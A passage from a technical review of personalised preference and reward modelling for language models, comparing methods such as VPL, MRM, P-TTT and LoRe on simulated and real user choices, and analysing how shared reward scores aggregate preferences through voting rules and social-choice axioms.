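Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on simulated users built from UltraFeedback, a collection of AI answers that GPT-4 had rated on several qualities. In the UF-P-2 test, some users always pick the more helpful answer and the rest always pick the more honest one. UF-P-4 adds users who prefer the answer that follows instructions better and users who prefer the more truthful one. Later papers repeated both tests with other language models. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

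| Experiment | UF-P-2, shared model | UF-P-2, VPL | UF-P-4, shared model | UF-P-4, VPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poddar and colleagues, GPT-2 | 49.8 | 74.8 | 53.5 | 61.5 |
| Kim and Kim, Llama with 3 billion parameters | 62.3 | 62.4 | 57.1 | 57.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen with 0.5 billion parameters | 49.9 | 50.2 | 58.4 | 57.7 |

VPL's 25-point advantage on UF-P-2 shrank to almost nothing in both later experiments. The experiments used different language models, and the shared model's different scores suggest that the mix of pairs or users also varied. But UF-P-2 should be easy for any method that models individual users. Poddar and colleagues had removed the pairs on which the two types of user agreed, so a single choice reveals a user's type to an encoder that can tell which response is more honest.

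Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attribute the failure to posterior collapse. The KL penalty is zero if the encoder outputs the standard prior for every user. When the second network can already predict many choices from the text alone, training can settle on that solution, leaving z with no information about the user. On UF-P-4 this happened at every value of β they tried, and VPL's accuracy stayed at the shared model's level. Collapse can't be the whole explanation, though, because at one value of β on UF-P-2, about 90 per cent of the components of z varied between users and accuracy was still within about 0.1 points of the shared model's.

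Their remedy, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), creates an artificial opposite for each user by reversing all of that user's choices. It then trains the encoder to give the two users opposite means and equal variances. With a prior centred on zero, the per-user weight model has this property without being trained for it. Reversing every choice turns each dᵢ into −dᵢ, which changes the ridge estimate from w to −w. The curvature matrix Q, which determines the uncertainty, stays the same because it contains only products of dᵢ with itself.

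SPL also gives z a more flexible distribution and lets it rescale the answer's embedding. This raised accuracy from about 57 to 62 per cent on UF-P-4, but by only about one point on UF-P-2. Kim and Kim did not compare SPL with per-user weights.

### Learning a good starting point

Meta-learning keeps the weighted sum and changes how the program fits it. In Cai and colleagues' meta reward modelling, or MRM, each person's weights start at a common value w₀ and take one step in the direction that makes that person's choices more probable:

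w = w₀ + α Σᵢ (1 − σ(w₀·dᵢ)) dᵢ

An outer loop then adjusts w₀ and the shared features so that the weights after this step predict the person's other choices well.

Taking one gradient step from a shared starting weight w₀ gives estimates close to those from the shared prior in an earlier section. With w₀ = 2 and a step size of α = 0.5, Ana, who chose the shorter answer five times out of five, gets a weight of 2.30, and Dora, who chose the longer one four times out of five, gets 0.30. The prior, with a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, gave 2.41 and 0.22. The estimates are similar because a single step limits how far the weight can move from w₀, much as a penalty on that distance would.

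MRM also gives more influence during training to people whose choices it predicts badly. Removing the learned starting point lowered its accuracy on real people's choices in the PRISM data from 64.8 to 63.1 per cent, while removing the extra influence lowered it only to 64.5. Using more than two learned features made no noticeable difference.

### Describing a person in words

A language model can also read a person's choices directly, or a description of that person. PLUS (2026) trains a model to write a short summary of someone's preferences, which is then given to the reward model. SynthesizeMe has a language model infer a persona from the choices. A person can read and correct the summary or persona, but not a VPL vector.

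In a test by Shenfeld and colleagues, people's own descriptions of what they want worked less well for personalising answers than the weights PReF inferred from choices. Answers written using PRISM participants' own instructions beat unpersonalised answers 61.9 per cent of the time, while PReF's answers beat them 76.7 per cent of the time after five choices and 80.2 per cent after ten. But language models judged the answers and had also supplied most of the judgments that PReF learned from, which probably helped PReF.

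Barreto and colleagues put ten choices by a simulated person with 13 likes and dislikes directly into prompts for Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Both models then predicted further choices no better than chance, while the reward-feature model was right about 70 per cent of the time. The comparison favoured the reward-feature model, which had trained on choices by other people with the same kinds of taste. The two language models date from 2024, so their failure is weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

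Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, looked for the cause in small reward models that they had trained to read four choices in the prompt. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on some of those pairs and kept only the cases where every simulated user who fitted the new labels would give the opposite answer to the next question. The models changed their prediction in only 14 per cent of these cases. They did use the pairs to some extent, because removing the pairs cut accuracy on the UF-P-2 training data from at least 97 per cent to about 49. But accuracy on new questions was only 52 to 53 per cent even with the pairs. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as recognising which questions a user had answered before. An instruction to pay attention to the labels didn't reliably help.

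### Test-time training is close to a weighted sum

Wang and colleagues' own method, P-TTT, stores a person's choices in the network's parameters instead. Let k(x) be the list of numbers that one layer computes at the end of answer x. For each pair the person has judged, the method changes that layer's matrix W by

W ← W + η v (k(chosen) − k(rejected))ᵀ

where v is a direction associated with high scores and η is the step size. The new matrix then scores the next answers. This takes no repeated optimisation, and it ran 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as putting the choices in the prompt.

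Although the method alters a neural network, its effect is simple in the one-layer case that the paper analyses. The person's choices change the score of answer x by

c (Σᵢ dᵢ)·k(x)

where dᵢ is k(chosen) − k(rejected) for pair i and c is a constant. This is a weighted sum of learned features, and the personal weights are proportional to Σᵢ dᵢ. Logistic regression starts in the same direction, since the slope of its log-likelihood at w = 0 is ½Σᵢ dᵢ. So P-TTT is roughly one step of per-user regression, added to a shared score, inside a network whose training makes that one step useful. The full method updates several layers, so the match is only approximate.

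P-TTT also has the sign symmetry described above. In the one-layer case, reversing all of a person's choices exactly reverses the effect of those choices on a score gap. P-TTT changed its prediction 78 per cent of the time in the label-swapping test.

The next table gives Wang and colleagues' results with the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and four choices per user. PersonalLLM is a test with 120 simulated people. GPO (group preference optimisation) is a small network that takes embeddings of the pairs a person has judged and predicts their next choice.

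| Method | How it represents the person | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shared model | not at all | 49.9 | 58.4 | 48.8 |
| choices in the prompt | text of the judged pairs | 53.3 | 60.5 | 51.1 |
| PLUS | written summary | 51.8 | 58.9 | 50.7 |
| GPO | embeddings of the judged pairs | 50.5 | 55.4 | 50.3 |
| VPL | vector from an encoder | 50.2 | 57.7 | 50.1 |
| SPL | vector from an encoder | 52.7 | 58.8 | 50.2 |
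| MRM | weights from a learned starting point | 69.6 | 59.4 | 58.2 |
| P-TTT | updated network parameters | 75.4 | 64.0 | 61.3 |

The two methods that amount to per-user weights, MRM and P-TTT, lead by a wide margin on UF-P-2 and PersonalLLM. The form of P-TTT's update seems to matter. Replacing its update rule with one designed for predicting the next word, while keeping its other parts, reduced accuracy on UF-P-2 to 50.1 per cent.

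However, the way the users were simulated gives these methods an advantage. Each user's preferences in PersonalLLM are a weighted sum of the scores of ten reward models, and each user in the other two tests follows a single rating, so there were no non-linear preferences for the non-linear models to capture.

### Other comparisons with per-user weights

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF, VPL and PAL with 5, 10 or 20 answers from each new user. Language models simulated the users, each of whom had two assigned traits. VPL improved with more answers per user but then levelled off.

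| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

It is unclear what these percentages measure, because the paper's text describes them as the area under the ROC curve (how well scores separate preferred answers from rejected ones), while the caption calls them win rates over unpersonalised answers. The ranking is the same either way. With five answers per user, the difference between PReF and VPL is within the margin of error, and from ten PReF is ahead. An encoder can recognise a familiar kind of person from a few answers, but it has to learn how to combine 20, whereas logistic regression combines them by design. Ideal points alone can't explain PAL's low figures, because a squared-distance model is a weighted sum with one extra feature. Too few prototypes or difficult training are more likely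 reasons.

Barreto and colleagues report that their reward-feature model was about as accurate as VPL on UltraFeedback users who were already in the training data (61.61 per cent against 61.49 per cent). They copied VPL's test as closely as they could but took VPL's accuracy from its original paper instead of running it again. They also tried non-linear networks with a vector for each person, but these did poorly after ten choices from a new user, probably because they had too many parameters to fit.

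The gaps between models are much smaller on real people's choices. On PRISM, Cai and colleagues measured accuracy of 64.3 per cent for VPL, 64.2 for GPO, 63.0 for LoRe and 61.5 for PAL, compared with 64.4 for a shared model. MRM reached 64.9 when it used the same underlying reward model as most of the others.

*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, September 2026) ranks GPO and VPL first among the methods it compares. A language model wrote 64 candidate texts explaining why a product or place would suit a particular user. Each method learned from up to eight of the user's earlier reviews, then picked one candidate. The score, ROUGE-L, measures how much wording the chosen text shares, in the same order, with the review the user actually wrote.

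| Method | Amazon | Yelp | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | 0.269 | 0.196 | 0.174 |
| VPL | 0.263 | 0.192 | 0.170 |
| PAL | 0.260 | 0.190 | 0.161 |
| PReF | 0.260 | 0.179 | 0.153 |
| LoRe | 0.250 | 0.180 | 0.154 |
| small ranking network, no labelled choices from the user | 0.264 | 0.191 | 0.169 |

This is poor evidence about modelling individuals. No user chose between the candidates; the researchers treated the one with the higher ROUGE-L as preferred. When they gave each user somebody else's fitted parameters, the scores changed by at most 0.0008, less than a tenth of GPO's lead over PReF on any of the three datasets. The candidates were already personalised, because the language model had read the user's profile before writing them. GPO and VPL were probably better at recognising a good candidate for anyone. SynthesizeMe's persona-based judge chose almost at random.

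### When does flexibility pay?

A flexible model of one person's preferences helps only when that person has made many choices and a weighted sum of features describes their tastes badly. The kidney studies met only the first condition, and separate neural networks did no better there than plain logistic regression. A preference for 200-word answers meets the second, because a single weight on length can't describe it, however many choices the person makes. But adding the square of length as a feature fixes this with one more weight, so a Gaussian process is most useful when nobody can guess the shape of the preference in advance and the options differ in only a few ways.

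Models trained on many people can learn those shapes for everyone. PReF and reward-feature models already do, since their features are non-linear functions of the text. VPL also lets the score depend non-linearly on the numbers that describe a person. Suppose answers come in eight lengths, and each person likes one length and is indifferent between the other seven. A single number z, the favourite length, describes a person completely. A weighted sum needs seven features, and so seven weights per person, to reproduce everyone's score gaps. A non-linear model that has learned this pattern from other people only has to estimate z for a new person.

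A model with per-user weights would learn just as fast if its prior had the right shape. Only eight sets of values for the seven weights occur in that population, so a model with that prior would be a latent-class model with eight types.

In both cases the advantage comes from learning which kinds of people exist, and that takes choices from many different people. The encoders for UF-P-2 and UF-P-4 were trained and tested on the same two and four kinds of user, respectively. Nothing in that training would make an encoder give a sensible z to somebody who cares mainly about brevity. Logistic regression on suitable features can still fit that person's weights, however unusual, once the person has answered enough questions.

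## What does one model of the whole population keep and lose?

A shared model pools everyone's choices and fits a single score, as is usual in training chatbots. Two other approaches keep more information about the population. One estimates how preferences are spread across people, without necessarily identifying who holds which preferences. The other fits a separate model to each person and combines the models' votes to make group decisions.

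### The 51 to 49 problem

Barreto and colleagues illustrate what a shared score loses with an example in which 51 per cent of people prefer one answer to a subjective question and 49 per cent prefer another. A system that can't tell people apart could always give the more popular answer, which disappoints 49 per cent of them every time. It could also give that answer 51 per cent of the time and the other answer the rest of the time, which disappoints everybody about half the time.

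Knowing the person first can only help. Let p be the probability that a particular person prefers A to B. Giving everybody A satisfies people with a probability equal to the average of p, and giving everybody B satisfies them with a probability of 1 minus that average. A system that knows the person can pick whichever option that person probably prefers, and so satisfies them with probability max(p, 1 − p). This is at least p and at least 1 − p for every person, so the same holds for the averages:

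average of max(p, 1 − p) ≥ max(average of p, 1 − average of p)

Suppose A is the more popular option overall, and each person picks A with probability p. Giving each person the option they usually pick, instead of always giving A, matches their choices more often by the average of max(0, 1 − 2p) across people. Only people who lean towards B contribute to this gain. For example, suppose 51 per cent of people pick A 80 per cent of the time, and the rest pick B 80 per cent of the time. Always giving A matches people's choices 50.6 per cent of the time, and knowing which option each person prefers raises this to 80 per cent.

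If each person picks A 51 per cent of the time, however, knowing who is choosing doesn't help predict the choice. The pooled choices look almost the same in the two cases, so a nearly even split doesn't by itself show that people disagree. Asking each person the same question repeatedly can show it, as it did with the kidney patients. Participants split 53 to 47 between them, but the average participant gave the same answer 86 per cent of the time.

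### When one score is the better choice

The inequality assumes that the system knows p, but in practice it has to estimate each person's preference from a few answers. If 90 per cent of people prefer A, a shared model satisfies 90 per cent of them, and a personal model does better only if it identifies people's preferences more than 90 per cent of the time. In the 51 to 49 case, it only has to be right more than 51 per cent of the time. A shared model is therefore hard to beat when people mostly agree or when the system has few answers from each of them. Barreto and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their error bound. If everyone has the same preferences, personalising the model can't lower the best achievable error, and it generally increases the number of examples needed. A prior centred on the population average is a compromise between a shared and a personal model.

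Predicting each person's choices also isn't enough to make a decision that binds everyone. A hospital with one kidney needs a single ranking of the patients, even when people disagree about who should get it. Producing that ranking requires a rule for combining their preferences.

### A shared score counts average wins

Fitting one set of Bradley-Terry scores to everyone's choices combines those choices by a voting rule, the Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the fitted scores rank options by their average probability of beating each of the others, provided that every option has its own score and people compare all pairs equally often.

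At the best fit without a penalty, the slope of the likelihood with respect to each option's score is zero, so the option's predicted average win rate equals its observed one. Because a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the ranking by score must match the ranking by observed win rate.

This ranking can contradict the majority. Suppose 60 per cent of people rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A.

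| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A majority prefers A to each of the other answers, but B gets the highest score. The fitted model gives A a 0.42 probability of beating B, although 60 per cent of people prefer A to B. If nobody had been shown C, A would have scored highest. The other answers a developer includes can therefore change which of two answers a shared model favours.

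The Borda count also ignores how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps school students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from rich families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. Suppose 80 per cent of users lose 1 point from seeing this information and 20 per cent gain 10. Including it gains users 1.2 points on average, but 80 per cent of them prefer the answer without it, so the shared model learns to leave it out. The paper proves that no method can always recover the average score from such comparisons, even with unlimited data, because a student who would gain 10 points gives the same answer as one who would gain 1.

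### Overruling a unanimous preference

A score for each option at least respects unanimity, because an answer that everybody prefers to another also has a higher Borda count. A shared score that is a weighted sum of features may not. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, tested such scores against two axioms from the theory of voting:

- **Pareto optimality:** if everybody prefers A to B, A must score higher than B.
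- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and some set of weights can produce it, the scores must give that ranking.

They proved that the Bradley-Terry fit can violate both, even if each person's preferences are a weighted sum of the same features. A fit that uses almost any other convex loss can too.

Their proof starts from three options with the features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), which we can call brevity and warmth. If 60 per cent of people have the weights (1, 1), the other 40 per cent have (−2, 1), and everyone always chooses the option with the higher score, then the first group ranks the options in the order listed and the second in reverse. If people compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting shared weights are about (0.27, 0). The shared weight on warmth is exactly zero, although both groups give warmth a weight of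 1.

In a new pair, the first answer is one unit warmer and 0.1 units less brief than the second. Both groups prefer the first answer, by 0.9 and 1.2 points respectively, but the shared model scores it 0.027 points lower than the second. Ge and colleagues add options to their original three until such a failure occurs among the options that people ranked.

Averaging weights fitted to each person separately avoids this failure. If every person's score favours the warmer answer, so does the average score. But the average depends on the length of each person's weight vector, and these lengths can't be compared between people from their choices alone. In the example, the average weight on brevity is −0.2. If the analyst first rescales each person's vector to length 1, the average becomes +0.07, so whether it favours brevity depends on the scaling convention.

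Ge and colleagues also found that no rule can guarantee Pareto optimality if it must produce a weighted sum and uses only the majority's preference in each pair. They propose a rule that satisfies both axioms. It ranks options from the top down, giving priority to those that beat many others by majority vote. It places an option only if some set of weights can still produce the ranking and the ranking reverses no unanimous preference.

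That rule requires everybody's ranking to come from a weighted sum. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop this requirement by adding a separate correction to each option's score. With length as the only feature, for example, no weight can rank a 200-word answer above both a 100-word and a 300-word one, but a bonus for the 200-word answer can. Their method finds the smallest total correction that satisfies the axioms. The corrections don't carry over to new answers, so a second version also tries to reduce the violations that remain without them. On real data with labelled annotators, this version's weights produced 16 per cent fewer violations than the Bradley-Terry weights. Nasipuri and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Hollender and Kraiczy that more flexible scores, polynomials of limited degree, also fail both axioms.

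### Scoring each answer with a distribution

Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, keeps one model for everybody but gives each answer a range of scores. In one version, a network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, and the predicted probability is

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. This is Thurstone's model with a different amount of noise for each option, except that the noise now includes disagreement between people. Another version gives a probability to each of several fixed score levels.

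The researchers summarise the disagreement with r², the variance of the answers' mean scores divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance within answers. It is 1 if an answer's text completely determines its score, and lower if the score also depends on information the model doesn't have.

The method was tested on comparisons in which some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The models were not told which instruction a rater had followed. For the version with means and standard deviations, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. The lower value on the combined data shows that the method detected the hidden difference.

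The next table shows how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to trick chatbots. The cautious models rank each answer by the score it has a 99 per cent chance of exceeding.

| Model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| single score | helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| single score | harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
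| single score | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| mean and deviation, ranked by mean | both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| mean and deviation, cautious | both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| fixed levels, ranked by mean | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| fixed levels, cautious | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributions helped only when the system used them to avoid divisive answers. When it ranked answers by the distributions' means, both versions did worse than the single score. The disagreement in this test also came from two sets of instructions, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the method describes differences in taste.

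A wide distribution doesn't show who would dislike an answer, or whether the spread comes from disagreement between people or from individuals making inconsistent choices. The formula also treats the scores of A and B as independent. If two answers are equally divisive but everybody finds A slightly better, independent scores imply that the probability of someone preferring A is close to 50%. Per-user weights can represent this case, because the features that divide people cancel out of the comparison.

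### One question per person, or two?

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, work out how much anonymous choices can reveal about a population when each person's scores are weighted sums of known features. They assume that each person's weight vector has length 1 and that the analyst can ask about any combination of feature differences.

One comparison per person is enough to find the average weights. The analyst picks a random direction u for each person and asks them to compare two options whose feature differences are proportional to u. The analyst records u if the person picks the first option and zero otherwise. For someone with weights w, the average record over all directions points along w, because the directions for which they pick the first option are spread evenly around w. With two features, this average is w/π, so multiplying the whole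 population's average record by π gives its average weights, which in turn give the average score of any option. For d features and a permitted error of ε, the number of people needed grows as d/ε².

This is consistent with the proof that comparisons can't reveal average scores, because giving everybody weights of length 1 fixes by assumption how one person's points compare with another's. Under that assumption, nobody can care ten times as much as anybody else about everything.

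One comparison per person can't reveal how far people differ from the average, however. Consider two populations:

- In the split population, half the people have the weights (1, 0) and half have (−1, 0). They love or hate brevity and don't care about warmth.
- In the even population, people's weights point in every direction around the circle equally often.

Any single question divides both populations 50 to 50, except questions about warmth alone, on which the split population is indifferent. The average weights are zero in both populations. Any method that gets one unlabelled answer per person, including distributional preference learning, receives the same data from both.

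Suppose everyone answers two questions. In the first, one option is briefer than the other and equally warm. In the second, one option is both briefer and warmer, by equal amounts, so the directions of the feature differences in the two questions are 45 degrees apart.

| Options picked | Split population | Even population |
|---|---|---|
| the briefer one both times | 50% | 37.5% |
| the briefer one, then the longer one | 0% | 12.5% |
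| the longer one, then the briefer one | 0% | 12.5% |
| the longer one both times | 50% | 37.5% |

Everybody in the split population gives matching answers to the two questions, compared with 75 per cent of the even population. In the even population, a person's two answers differ only if their weights lie in one of two opposite 45-degree wedges, which together make up a quarter of the circle. Other pairs of questions 45 degrees apart can reverse this difference between the populations. For directions 70 and 115 degrees from pure brevity, on either side of pure warmth, nobody in the split population gives matching answers, but 75 per cent of the even population still does.

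The difference affects what a system should do, because warmer answers would upset nobody in the split population, while half of the even population would object.

Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person identify the entire distribution of weights. Learning the variances and correlations takes relatively few people, since the number needed grows roughly in proportion to d, the number of features. Finer details, such as whether the distribution is lopsided, take far more. For these third-order averages, the number of people that guarantees a good estimate grows as d² if everybody answers three questions, but as (d + 1)¹¹ if everybody answers two. With six features, those factors are 36 and about two billion. Both are upper bounds, so two questions may need far fewer people in practice.

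The results extend to people who choose with Bradley-Terry noise. If people are asked whether they strongly prefer an option, one answer per person can be enough to identify the distribution, for almost any fixed threshold of "strongly". But real responses to a prompt may not differ in every direction, and Ge and colleagues leave open the case where questions are restricted.

### More raters, or more answers from each?

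As the opening section mentioned, the error bound of Barreto and colleagues favours a single comparison per rater. With m raters and n comparisons from each, the gap between a model's average loss on the training data and its average loss across the population is at most

[g + √(g² + 18gm(V₁/n + V₂))] / 3m

with probability 1 − δ, where g = ln(2/δ). V₁ measures how much the loss varies between one person's comparisons, and V₂ how much the average loss varies between people. More comparisons per rater shrink only V₁'s contribution, while more raters shrink both. The table uses V₁ = 0.04, V₂ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 as an example, with losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

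| Raters | Comparisons from each | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 100 | unlimited | 0.042 |

For fitting one model of the whole population, a thousand raters who answer ten questions each are better than a hundred raters, however many questions they answer, because a hundred people may not be typical of the population.

This advice is sound for checking a given model, but per-user weights also have to be fitted. To apply their bound to a model that adapts, Barreto and colleagues treat the fitting as part of the model. Before each prediction for a person, the model estimates that person's weights from a separate set of their answers. The bound does not count those answers, so if fitting takes 30, a test with one comparison per rater needs 31 answers from each rater.

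Labels showing who made each choice are also useless if every rater makes only one choice, because no two choices share a label. The data are then the same as in a survey that asks each person one question, and can't be used to tell the split population from the even one. Learning which features divide people takes at least two answers from each rater, and usually more. A developer therefore needs many raters to learn features that suit the population, several answers from each rater to see how tastes vary, and a few dozen answers from any newcomer whose own weights matter.

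### Letting individual models vote

When one decision applies to everyone, each person's weights can be used to vote on it. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) tried this in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, using 18 million comparisons that 1.3 million people made on the Moral Machine, a website that asked whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. Their system estimates each person's weights with a version of Thurstone's model and combines the individual models into one summary model. It uses the summary model to predict how people would rank the options in a new dilemma, then applies a voting rule to choose one.

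The choice of voting rule rarely matters under the summary model, which gives each option one typical score and adds noise of the same size to all of them. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the option with the highest typical score wins or ties for first under any rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for moving up in someone's ranking. Most common rules, including the Borda count, meet these conditions.

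The summary makes the calculation easy only because it has already merged the voters. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) explain in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* that the system averages people's weights. If half the voters love brevity and half hate it, the average makes them look as if they hardly care about it.

WeBuildAI, a project by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues on distributing donated food, used a separate model for each voter. According to Feffer and colleagues, volunteers at a nonprofit built their models through pairwise comparisons, and a Borda count combined the resulting preferences. A shared Bradley-Terry score also amounts to a Borda count, but over the options in the training data, whereas with individual models the count can be limited to the options available now. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, if C were unavailable, the individual models would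 favour A over B by 60 to 40, while the shared score would still favour B.

Voting requires a usable model of each voter. Moral Machine visitors gave only 13 or 14 answers each, and *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) notes that individual models fitted to so few answers are inaccurate. It used one model per country instead. The majority's choice can still win if the models' errors are independent. For example, if 60 per cent of people prefer A and each model is right 70 per cent of the time, A gets 54 per cent of the votes. Shrinking everybody's weights towards the population average is riskier, because if the shrinkage is strong enough, every model predicts the majority's choice and a 60 to 40 split looks unanimous.

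Minorities can fare badly even when the models are perfect. Feffer and colleagues analyse two groups, each with a single set of weights shared by all its members, and ask how often the minority gets its way when the groups disagree. The table applies their formula to a minority of 30 per cent and adds two other ways of deciding.

| Angle between the groups' weights | Averaged weights | Majority vote | A random person decides |
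|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 29% | 0% | 30% |
| 90° | 26% | 0% | 30% |
| 150° | 13% | 0% | 30% |

Averaging gives the minority less than its share, and the shortfall grows as the two groups disagree more, but a majority vote on each case gives the minority nothing. If people can report their own weights, averaging also rewards exaggeration, because the majority can always overstate its position enough to make the average equal its true weights. Letting a randomly chosen person decide removes the incentive to lie but leaves a serious decision to chance.

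With three or more options, the majority may not have a consistent preference. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) describes cycles in which most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C and most prefer C to A. The Ranked Pairs voting rule breaks such a cycle by ignoring the majority with the smallest margin. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 shows that no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can always respect unanimity, rank each pair using only people's preferences between those two options, and avoid giving one person all the power.

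A group that faces many decisions can also share out the wins over time. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* tests voting rules designed to do this, using the country models as voters in 100 successive rounds. Under such rules, a 30 per cent minority could prevail in roughly 30 per cent of disputes without drawing lots. But the individual models can't be used to tell whether people want that, because a wish for proportional outcomes may not show up in the pairwise choices used to fit them, which is the problem Flanigan and Si identified.

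## Do per-user weights predict real people better than a shared model?

A model with per-user weights can beat a shared model without learning anything about individuals, because it may just have better features or a better-chosen penalty. A fair test uses the same features and choices for both models. It also compares how well each person's own weights and someone else's predict that person's held-out choices. If both predict equally well, the person's own weights contain nothing useful that is specific to them.

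The two comparisons can give different answers. Suppose people's true weights on brevity vary around a known average with standard deviation τ, and each person's estimate has a standard error s of 0.55, the value after 20 comparisons in an earlier example. The table shows the expected squared distance between each set of weights and a person's true weight.

| Weights used | Formula | Similar tastes (τ = 0.3) | Varied tastes (τ = 1) |
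|---|---|---|---|
| shared | τ² | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| the person's own | s² | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| another person's | 2τ² + s² | 0.48 | 2.30 |
| the person's own, shrunk towards the average | τ²s²/(τ² + s²) | 0.07 | 0.23 |

When tastes are similar, Ana's own unshrunk weights predict her choices better than a stranger's weights but worse than the shared ones, because the estimation error is larger than the difference in taste. Doing better than a stranger's weights is evidence that people differ, but doing better than the shared weights also requires enough data to estimate those differences well. With the right amount of shrinkage, personal weights should never do worse than shared ones on average.

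If per-user weights don't improve predictions, people's preferences may be alike, or the method may be too weak to detect their differences. To tell which, researchers can add simulated choices based on a known preference to the data and check whether the method finds it.

### Choices by simulated users, reward models and people

Personal models have their largest advantages in tests where people did not make the choices. The next table gives percentage accuracy for new users who had each made a few choices. The PRISM figures come from Cai and colleagues and the rest from Xu and colleagues. LoRe is the method with learned features and non-negative weights, and the off-the-shelf reward model was not trained on the dataset.

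| Dataset | Who made the choices | Off-the-shelf reward model | Shared model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | mixtures of ten reward models | 82.4 | 89.0 | 94.0 |
| HelpSteer2 | simulated users with random weights on human ratings | 67.4 | 63.2 | 70.1 |
| Reddit TLDR | 40 people comparing summaries | 64.6 | 65.2 | 67.7 |
| Chatbot Arena | 38 people comparing chatbot answers | 76.9 | 78.1 | 78.4 |
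| PRISM | 1,287 people comparing chatbot answers | 59.5 | 64.2 | 63.1 |

LoRe beats the better of the two impersonal models by 5.0 points on PersonalLLM, 2.7 on HelpSteer2 and 2.5 on Reddit TLDR. Its lead is close to zero on Chatbot Arena, and it trails on PRISM.

Researchers choose how much simulated users disagree. Bose and colleagues varied the amount of disagreement in PersonalLLM, and LoRe's lead over the shared model for new users was 3.0 points when tastes were most alike and 6.9 when they were most diverse. Such tests can show that a method works when tastes differ, but they can't measure how much real people's tastes differ.

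The PRISM results for PReF belong with the simulations. Shenfeld and colleagues used the profiles of real PRISM participants, but GPT-4o played the participants and guessed their choices, roughly 110,000 in all. The researchers also made disagreement likely by selecting 2,262 controversial prompts and, for each one, having another language model rewrite an answer from PRISM to suit a randomly drawn participant.

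### Removing the personal part

In November 2026, Eldagla and colleagues reported a more direct test on real choices. Their method, reward basis decomposition (described earlier), splits each person's weights into a population part w̄ and a personal part δᵤ. They measured the personal part's contribution by setting every δᵤ to zero after fitting.

The researchers used two datasets of human choices. PRISM contains about 8,000 live conversations, many about values, between 21 language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries. They kept 1,029 of these people, with a median of 15 held-out pairs each. Community Alignment is a study of 15,000 people in five countries. They drew 200 people with at least 50 usable pairs from its English-speaking part, and the median person had 225. The features were combinations of 4,096 numbers that a frozen reward model, Skywork, computes for each answer.

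On Community Alignment, the fitted model was 3.0 percentage points more accurate than the original reward model, which was right 64.0 per cent of the time. The whole gain came from the population part of the fitted model. The personal part changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points.

The researchers checked whether their penalty had suppressed real differences between people. Removing the penalty on δᵤ made no difference (−0.0012 ± 0.0024), and neither did using only people with at least 200 or 250 pairs. They also tried a version with a single feature, in which two people can favour different answers only if their weights have opposite signs. Only 13 of 1,000 individual-user fits had the opposite sign.

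To test adaptation, they fitted the features and w̄ to 140 people and then estimated δᵤ for each of 60 new people.

| Pairs from each new person | Population part only | With the personal part | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The drop after five pairs is within the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence that adaptation does harm. But all four differences are negative, which suggests that the method shrinks new people's weights too little.

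On both datasets, a person's own weights also predicted their choices no better than the weights of another person chosen at random. The researchers then split 941 Community Alignment users in half and fitted a population direction to each half. The first half's direction predicted the second half's choices with 67.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 67.2 per cent for the second half's own direction.

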